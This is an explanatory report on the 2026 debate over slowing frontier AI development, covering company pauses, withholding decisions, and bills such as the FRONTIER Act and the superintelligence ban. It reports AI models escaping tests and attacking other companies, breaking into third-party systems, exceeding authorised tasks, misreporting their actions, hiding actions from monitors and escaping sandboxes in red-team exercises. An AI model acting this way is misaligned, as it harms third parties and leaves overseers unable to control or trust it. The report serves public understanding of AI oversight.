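# Justifications for a Law Slowing Frontier AI Development Across All Developers

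## The disagreement over who should slow AI development

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the best known. In September 2026 leading figures in the industry disagreed in public over whether AI was improving faster than safety work could follow and, if so, whether each company should slow its own development or governments should slow all companies at once. By early December the US Congress had several bills on the matter before it but had passed none.

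Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, started the argument on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which had sped progress up sharply since the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside assessors the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. In a later passage, reproduced in The American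 Conservative's hostile opinion piece *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, answered three days later on X. He wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allows, and can ensure this by itself. AP (2026) read the post as a break with the call for a coordinated slowdown. On the same day Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument at a conference. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". According to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Huang thought new laws unnecessary and called the choice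 between speed and safety a false one.

### Responsibility, incentive, ability

Zuckerberg's sentence holds three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Responsibility here means that whoever trains a model ought to make sure it is safe. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies this, and Amodei doesn't either. But the company's duty doesn't settle whether the state should check. Cities inspect restaurant kitchens, for example, even though the owners already have a duty to keep them clean.

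Zuckerberg gave two reasons why AI labs have an incentive to build safely. The first is that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", as The Standard quoted him in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. The second is that a lab whose model causes harm faces "significant" liability. Customers can reject a product that fails them, but everyone else has to rely on liability for protection.

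Zuckerberg argued that a company is able to slow down while its rivals carry on, and he cited Meta's own conduct as evidence. Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months, was already bringing in independent evaluators in several areas, and had committed most of its computing power to serving users. He said other labs could do the same. Two months earlier, many of the industry's own researchers had contradicted this claim in a letter described below.

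### What a company would be slowing

An AI model begins as a very large set of numbers. In *training*, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, uses enormous quantities of text and other material. Later stages shape the model's behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. *Internal use* means use by the developer's own staff, including for AI research, and the public may not know about it. *Release* means giving outsiders access, either through a paid service or by letting them download the model.

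All of this uses *compute*, which means the number of calculations a job requires or, more loosely, the chips and electricity used to perform them. Training with more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Compute is also easier to measure than capability, which makes it an appealing basis for rules.

The stages matter because the parties were not all talking about the same one. Huang spoke of a "product", a word that best fits release, and Zuckerberg's main example was also a late release. Amodei worries largely about earlier stages. OpenAI was testing a model it had not yet released when its agents reached Hugging Face, and AI that helps to build AI does so inside the company. A firm that keeps a model off the market can therefore still run much of the risk that worries him.

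*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Suppose someone asks an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent is misaligned, even if nobody is hurt. Misuse is a separate problem, as when a model competently helps a criminal break into a bank. Zuckerberg's argument from customers does not apply to that case, because the criminal is a customer who gets the help they wanted.

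*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, and it is "full" when no human takes part. Partial self-improvement is already under way, with people still directing the work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, by its own count, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Many researchers worry that the gains will compound as each better model speeds up work on the next, a concern Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Nobody knows how strong the effect will be. Code is only one input to research, so a company that writes code five times faster does not necessarily make discoveries five times faster.

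A *pause* is a complete stop to a defined activity, such as training above a set size, for a time or until a condition is met, while a *slowdown* lets the work continue but lowers the rate at which capabilities improve. Since July 2026, people in the industry have mostly used the term *pacing*, meaning holding capability gains to a rate that safety work can match. Amodei said explicitly in September that pacing does not mean halting.

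### From July to December 2026

On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 names, and Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that society might need to buy time, but that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governmental tools for pacing automated AI development.

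That passage on competition contradicts what Zuckerberg would claim about ability in September. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, was one of the signers.

Still, the signers ask for tools to slow AI development without asking anyone to use them. They also disagree about the details, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped that they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. The letter is decent evidence that many insiders doubt a company can slow down alone,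 but poor evidence that they want a law.

Amodei's September essay went further by asking for limits now. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it within hours. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that his company need not wait for legislation, as AP reported in *The problem with slowing down AI*. President Donald Trump played down the danger on 14 September, saying that the United States already had guardrails and that China would benefit from doubts about AI.

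In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence), and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of the three (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

Later that month, Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and deals largely with internal and external auditors, though it leaves open the possibility of regulation. Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it without contradicting what they had said two weeks before.

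On 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Trump told reporters the next day that he expected to get along with them, "but I have the power of the veto" (Reuters, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes. Even a united Democratic party would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A law that slows AI development therefore needs either the president's consent or the votes of many Republicans.

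It is hard to say whether voters asked for such a law. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question asked about the two together, and someone angry about a nearby data centre's power consumption may have no view on frontier models. A September poll by AP and the research centre NORC is more relevant, because it found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That result still doesn't show what they would want the government to do about it.

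On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but repeated that he thought it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Some legislators thought this was far too little. Representative Greg Casar replied the same night that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and pointed to a bill that he and Sanders had written, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

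In early December, bills and drafts were circulating in both parties, and AP found no consensus on which ideas could survive into a final text. A new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. On 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Huang at a hearing prompted by fears that advanced chips could have reached China. She said afterward that his conduct showed why Congress could not leave such companies to police themselves. This inference is loose, because a chipmaker's handling of a security risk is weak evidence of whether an AI developer would hold back a dangerous model.

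### What a law would have to justify

If Anthropic came to believe that its next model was unsafe, that belief would be reason enough for it to hold the model back, because Anthropic owns the model and would bear most of the lost revenue. But the belief would not yet be a reason to stop Meta, which trains different models, may hold different evidence, and has a chief executive who thinks the company can manage its own pace. A law would overrule his judgement, with penalties for noncompliance. Its supporters therefore need a justification for binding every firm that goes beyond one firm's belief that its own model is unsafe.

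Zuckerberg's three claims are a natural starting point. If firms have enough incentive and ability to slow down when they should, a law adds burdens and little else. But even if competition prevents each firm from slowing on its own, a law could still be a mistake, for example because it rested on a bad estimate of the danger or because the work moved to a country the law does not reach.

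## What a developer does when it withholds its own model

Withholding is a developer's decision not to train, use or release one of its own models, or to delay doing so. The developer sets its own standard and need not publish its evidence. It needs nobody's permission, and it doesn't have to convince other developers that their models should be withheld too. It bears the cost and can reverse the decision whenever it likes, though none of this makes the decision insincere.

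Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January shows how little outsiders can verify about such a decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something. On 26 October, in the filing for its share sale, the company told investors that it was putting off pretraining by more than a month. That filing is the best outside evidence for this voluntary measure, because a false statement in it carries legal risk.

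The cost is no easier to check. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of his announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

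### Four things a developer can hold back

A developer can hold back a model's public release, its internal use, a training run, or the use of AI in research on successor models. A developer that holds back one of these can still go ahead with the others.

Release is the last step in developing a model, so a company that withholds a finished model can still use it to write code and run experiments, and can start its next training run on schedule. The company does lose income and customers' reports of faults, and over a year or two the lost income would probably slow its research, because large training runs are expensive. In the short run, however, withholding a model may even speed research up, because it frees chips that would otherwise serve customers. Zuckerberg came close to saying this in the September post covered in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated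 approach* (2026), where he recommended committing most compute to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". A company that withholds a model and gives the spare compute to its researchers does the opposite of what he recommended.

Early safety rules focused on release. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the deployment of any model above a set level of capability, beginning with GPT-4. The board did not cover earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. That focus was reasonable while the main worry was what customers might do with a model. But the attack on Hugging Face came from models in a test, and in August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

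Withholding a model from internal use restricts more than withholding its release, because the company's own researchers can't use it either. Delaying a training run postpones the next model, but researchers can continue with smaller experiments and may start the delayed run with better methods. Keeping AI from working on its successors targets recursive self-improvement while letting human research continue.

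### Models kept from the public

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a text for several paragraphs, but published only a small version. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in steps and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It continued its research during those nine months, and by May 2020 it had described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

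Anthropic had a more concrete reason to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations instead of the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding it back may well have been a commercial sacrifice, but it is much less clear that the delay slowed Anthropic's research, because the company still had access to the model.

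Meta's delay of its Muse agent by several months was also a delay of release. Zuckerberg gave safety and security as the reasons and added that Meta had not first called on everyone else to do the same, which counts in its favour. But he did not claim that Meta had stopped training models or using them internally. Meta's checks before release also don't catch everything. In early August, the company disclosed that a model it had recently released had broken into a third party's computer system, according to Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

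On 28 September, OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back. Rai described the release as shelved, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) described it as cancelled, but in either case the decision concerned the launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). OpenAI could therefore let its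 staff use a model that does not meet its bar for release.

How much protection withholding a model gives depends on what is wrong with the model. If the danger is that criminals will use it to hack, keeping it in-house removes most of the risk, provided nobody steals it. But GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was that it exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions, which a model can do as easily when working for an employee as for a customer. The employee's copy may also have access to the company's research systems.

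### Training that developers stopped

After the July attack, OpenAI held back a release and also restricted its own use of its models. It immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then checked each workload before letting it resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Altman wrote the same day that the company was still working to make the model generally available.

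Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well each attempt scores. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra was also on hold with no timetable for resuming it. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

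On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the critical level, and OpenAI launched it the same month, only weeks after the first pause on Astra. The short interval doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early. It had isolated its research systems more strictly and built new monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. But OpenAI both chose these measures and decided that they were sufficient. Its own research in 2025 had found that a model that knows it is under observation can learn to write reasoning that hides its intentions.

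OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and the internal running of frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

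OpenAI kept releasing products during those 11 days. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week that its most advanced training was paused, and it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later. Someone looking only at its releases could have concluded that OpenAI was either speeding up or slowing down.

Outsiders could only partly judge whether it was safe to resume. On 22 October, METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

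Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused work on unreleased models, including some training, for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's November measures and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

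Anthropic used the delay partly to reassign staff. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. The company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress in January. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

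Anthropic also put the general release of some frontier models on hold until it has better systems for detecting misuse, but it did not stop releasing models altogether. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether it is substantial for safety depends on how fast Anthropic progresses the rest of the time. In November, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic stopped much less than all its work, but on that estimate, even a company that stopped entirely for six weeks and then worked for six would have made as much progress over the twelve weeks as it made in twelve weeks the year before.

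### A standard that the company can rewrite

Anthropic has the longest record of writing down in advance when it would hold back. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

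Anthropic's old pledge required a pause if a model had a serious fault and no adequate safeguard against it. Now Anthropic also has to consider its rivals. If it is well ahead of them, it should hold back, but if they are level, it may continue with the same faulty model. There is a case for the change, since stopping alone may simply leave the lead to a less careful company. But the promise is now weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

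Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training within months of Transformer's report on the new policy, so the report's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was premature. A company can do more than its policy requires, but Anthropic gave up its advance commitment to pause, which outsiders could have relied on.

The company had loosened its terms before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time any of its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having done everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth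 level, though the promised tests for early warning signs were still missing. A company should be able to correct its rules as it learns more about AI risk, and some of the 2023 rules may have been poor, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a rule or backing out of a commitment.

In November Amodei made a broader promise, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As the blogger thezvi complained, he did not explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong, or why it would then stop. The objection is good because the promise depends on the company's belief, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars has strong reasons to keep that belief. Amodei seems to accept part of this, since in the same essay he warned against treating self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete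 solution.

### A model kept from the public and used to build the next one

Suppose a developer finishes a model, judges it too dangerous to sell, and uses it to help build the next one. The developer may have given up billions in revenue, but its research continues, perhaps faster than if it had released the model, because it doesn't need chips to serve the model to customers. If the next model is even more dangerous, the company can keep that one in-house too and use it to build a third. It could do this for several generations without breaking any promise about release, and to the public it would look like a cautious company with an ageing product.

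Such a company still does some good by withholding its model. It has kept a dangerous tool from criminals, it has fewer users to watch, and it can shut the model down without cutting off any customers. Its safety researchers also need access to the model to study it. Some internal use directly improves security. For example, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Claude is helping it replace outside software with safer versions. A ban on all internal use would stop this work too. The company in the example deserves credit only for holding back release, because it is continuing development.

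The example is close to current practice. METR's researchers thought that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI assistance, and a company gets that assistance whether or not it sells the model.

Under its other November measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

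A two-week wait delays a company's research by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old one they do what would have taken just under 12 days with the new one, so the rule sets them back by a little over two days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore delays a company more when the jump in capability is larger, which is sensible. It also gives the company two weeks to look for faults before the model helps build its successor.

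Alignment and security work is exempt and can begin as soon as Anthropic approves a model for internal use. The company decides what counts as such work, and the boundary is unclear. For example, training a model to follow long instructions faithfully makes it both safer and a better researcher.

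## What a law binding every developer would do

Anthropic's two-week wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it at any time. A mandated slowdown is a slowdown or pause that a law imposes on every developer in a defined class, with penalties for violations. People who disagree with such a law still have to obey it, so legislators must settle in advance many details that a company holding back its own model can leave vague.

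Legislators writing such a law would have to choose which activity to restrict, what triggers the restriction, which firms it covers, how long it lasts, who decides, and what the penalty is. Suppose Congress barred every company that spends more than $1 billion on AI from training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before 2028, and told the Commerce Department to fine offenders by the day. Changing one term could make this a very different law. If it restricted release instead of training, companies could keep building stronger models for their own researchers. If it ended when an official judged training safe, it might last a month or a decade. If the fine were small, a rich company might pay it and keep training.

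### General rules and individual orders

A health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant and closes its kitchen is making an individual order, which binds one named firm after a finding about that firm. A city that bans raw oysters in all restaurants in August is making a general rule. The owner of the closed kitchen can reopen it by getting rid of the rats, but an oyster bar can't escape the ban by proving that its oysters are fresh, because the ban isn't based on a finding about that bar.

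An official needs evidence about a particular OpenAI model to suspend work on it. Congress needs more than that to stop OpenAI, Meta and Google together. It needs reason to think that the danger comes from something they all do, or that nobody can tell the safe developers from the unsafe ones in time.

Many laws combine the two. An approval system for medicines forbids everyone to sell a new drug, then lets each company sell its own once it shows that the drug is safe. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, whereas under an individual order the government has to show danger before it can stop the work.

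### The main proposals

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a pure general rule. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard. It would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a named model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to committee on 23 July. Amodei has proposed five principles, which he calls an early outline, but no bill. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI describes the principles in detail.

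| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act (emergency orders) | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems, and deploying unreleased ones; building or deploying superintelligence | Development, deployment or internal use of a named model, or any part of these | Using a much more capable model to build its successors; training, internal use or release that carries unacceptable risk |
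| Trigger | At least 10²⁵ training operations for the pause; capability for the permanent ban | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" from a model above 10²⁶ operations | A large gain in capability for the wait; capability thresholds without matching safety for the rest |
| Firms covered | Anyone developing such a system | The developer named in the order, with its affiliates and successors | Frontier developers only |
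| Duration | Pause until a new department has staff and rules; ban permanent | Up to 45 days provisionally, then up to 90 days at a time | 60 to 90 days for the wait, with extensions possible; otherwise until safety catches up |
| Who decides | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, with later review in court | A qualified agency |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; a 10-year ban from the industry; a "corporate death penalty" | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful breach | Compliance compulsory, as in aviation or medicines |

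The ban bill restricts the most activity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar as saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Models already on sale could apparently stay on the market. But if the ban on modifying covered systems has no exceptions, a developer that found a dangerous fault in one of those models could not retrain it to fix the fault. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem by exempting safety work, but the boundary between safety work and other research is unclear, as it is in Anthropic's 14-day rule.

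An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could be much narrower. The Secretary could, for example, forbid a company to use a model in one kind of research without restricting the company's other work. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. If a company kept a dangerous model in-house and used it to build the next one, the order would therefore cover the new model in some cases. If the old model only wrote code for the new one, the clause on later models probably wouldn't apply, though the Secretary could still restrict the old model's internal use.

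Amodei's wait is longer than Anthropic's own and would slow research more. By the calculation used earlier for the 14-day rule, a company loses 30 to 45 days if the new model would double its researchers' speed, and 10 to 15 days if it would make them only 20% faster. A developer that doubled its researchers' speed twice a year would therefore lose between a sixth and a quarter of the year. It would also have a reason to improve its models in steps each too small to count as "much more capable", a term the agency would have to define.

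#### What sets off the restriction

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might have banned models already on sale. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed people across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

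But the bill also bans what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This could be the stricter ban. OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, which evidently also deceived people sometimes. The ban might cover most frontier models if any capacity for deception counts, but if only a high level counts, someone has to set that level and find a reliable test for it.

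The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could probably act against a model that has become dangerous without showing that an attack is days away. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that nobody is meaningfully overseeing, or a model's escape from control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", so the disaster itself could be some way off.

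In principle, the Secretary could serve orders on all frontier developers on the same day. But each order would have to name a developer and its models, and each final order would need a written finding about them. Meta could argue that its model differs from OpenAI's, and the Secretary would have to answer that argument. The same argument would not exempt Meta from the ban bill's pause.

#### When it ends, and who ends it

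The ban bill's pause has no fixed end. It would last until the new department is fully staffed and has established the required safety rules, which gives great power to whoever fills the posts. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, or end it quickly by installing officials who write minimal rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before deploying them to the public.

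The FRONTIER Act sets much tighter limits. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of risk and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order needs the full written finding and lasts 90 days, so the two orders together could stop a model for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The Secretary can renew an order any number of times, but needs fresh evidence each time and has to lift the order once the risk has passed.

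The Secretary is a political appointee and could issue an order against the advice of the bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A wrongly suspended company might therefore lose six weeks without getting before a judge.

Some people who want a slowdown want something milder than any of these proposals. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, as writing that he and most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown that would still let AI improve much faster than it does today. A law imposing this kind of slowdown would limit future acceleration and might not restrict anyone when it took effect.

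#### Penalties and support

A company that defied a 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act for all 90 days could owe $900 million. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, that may be less than the value of staying ahead. The threat of prison for the people responsible, and a court's power to order compliance, would probably deter it more. The ban bill's penalties are harsher, with up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly breach certain provisions. Its sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Diario TI's account of Amodei's outline mentions no specific penalty.

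Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the strictest option, the ban bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Their endorsements are better evidence than the July letter that some insiders want a law, though they don't show how many do. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

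Amodei's critics doubt that Anthropic will press for everything in his outline. Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that the company lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive's essays recommend. A draft law by Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state AI laws, whereas Amodei's November essay asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been an opening position in negotiations. Either way, his outline is a poor guide to the legislative text Anthropic would support.

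### What 10²⁵ operations covers

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion of them. A developer with 100,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second can reach that total in about three days. The same chips would take about a month to reach the FRONTIER Act's figure of 10²⁶.

The lower number covers far more than the newest models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the earliest being GPT-4 from March 2023. The pause would therefore stop a company from training a new model on the scale of GPT-4, which the public had been using for over three years. The new department's secretary would adjust the number every year, but might not be in office when the pause begins.

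A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, more developers train models that exceed the threshold but no longer stand out, and the law covers firms it has no reason to cover. Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A dangerous model could then fall below a threshold that once covered every model with similar abilities.

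The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers became able to train dangerous models with compute below the threshold, Congress would have to amend the law before emergency orders could apply to those models.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds partly because they track danger more closely than compute thresholds do. They are also less likely to become outdated as training gets more efficient, since a model that can break into well-protected systems is just as worrying if it took a tenth of the compute to train. But a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, while it can only estimate the finished model's abilities. Tests can also miss an ability, especially if the model behaves differently under observation. A sensible law might use compute to decide which models to examine and capability to decide which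 ones to stop. Amodei's outline leaves an agency to set the thresholds, so nobody can yet say which models they would stop.

### Measures that would not slow everyone

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The department would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, as Rep. Lieu's office explains in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Every covered company would have to build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend its systems, but would have to use them only under individual orders, so the bill doesn't mandate a general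 slowdown. The signers of the July letter requested a similar tool.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can already require an individual company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. The act also sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk. The developer of such a model has extra duties but may keep training.

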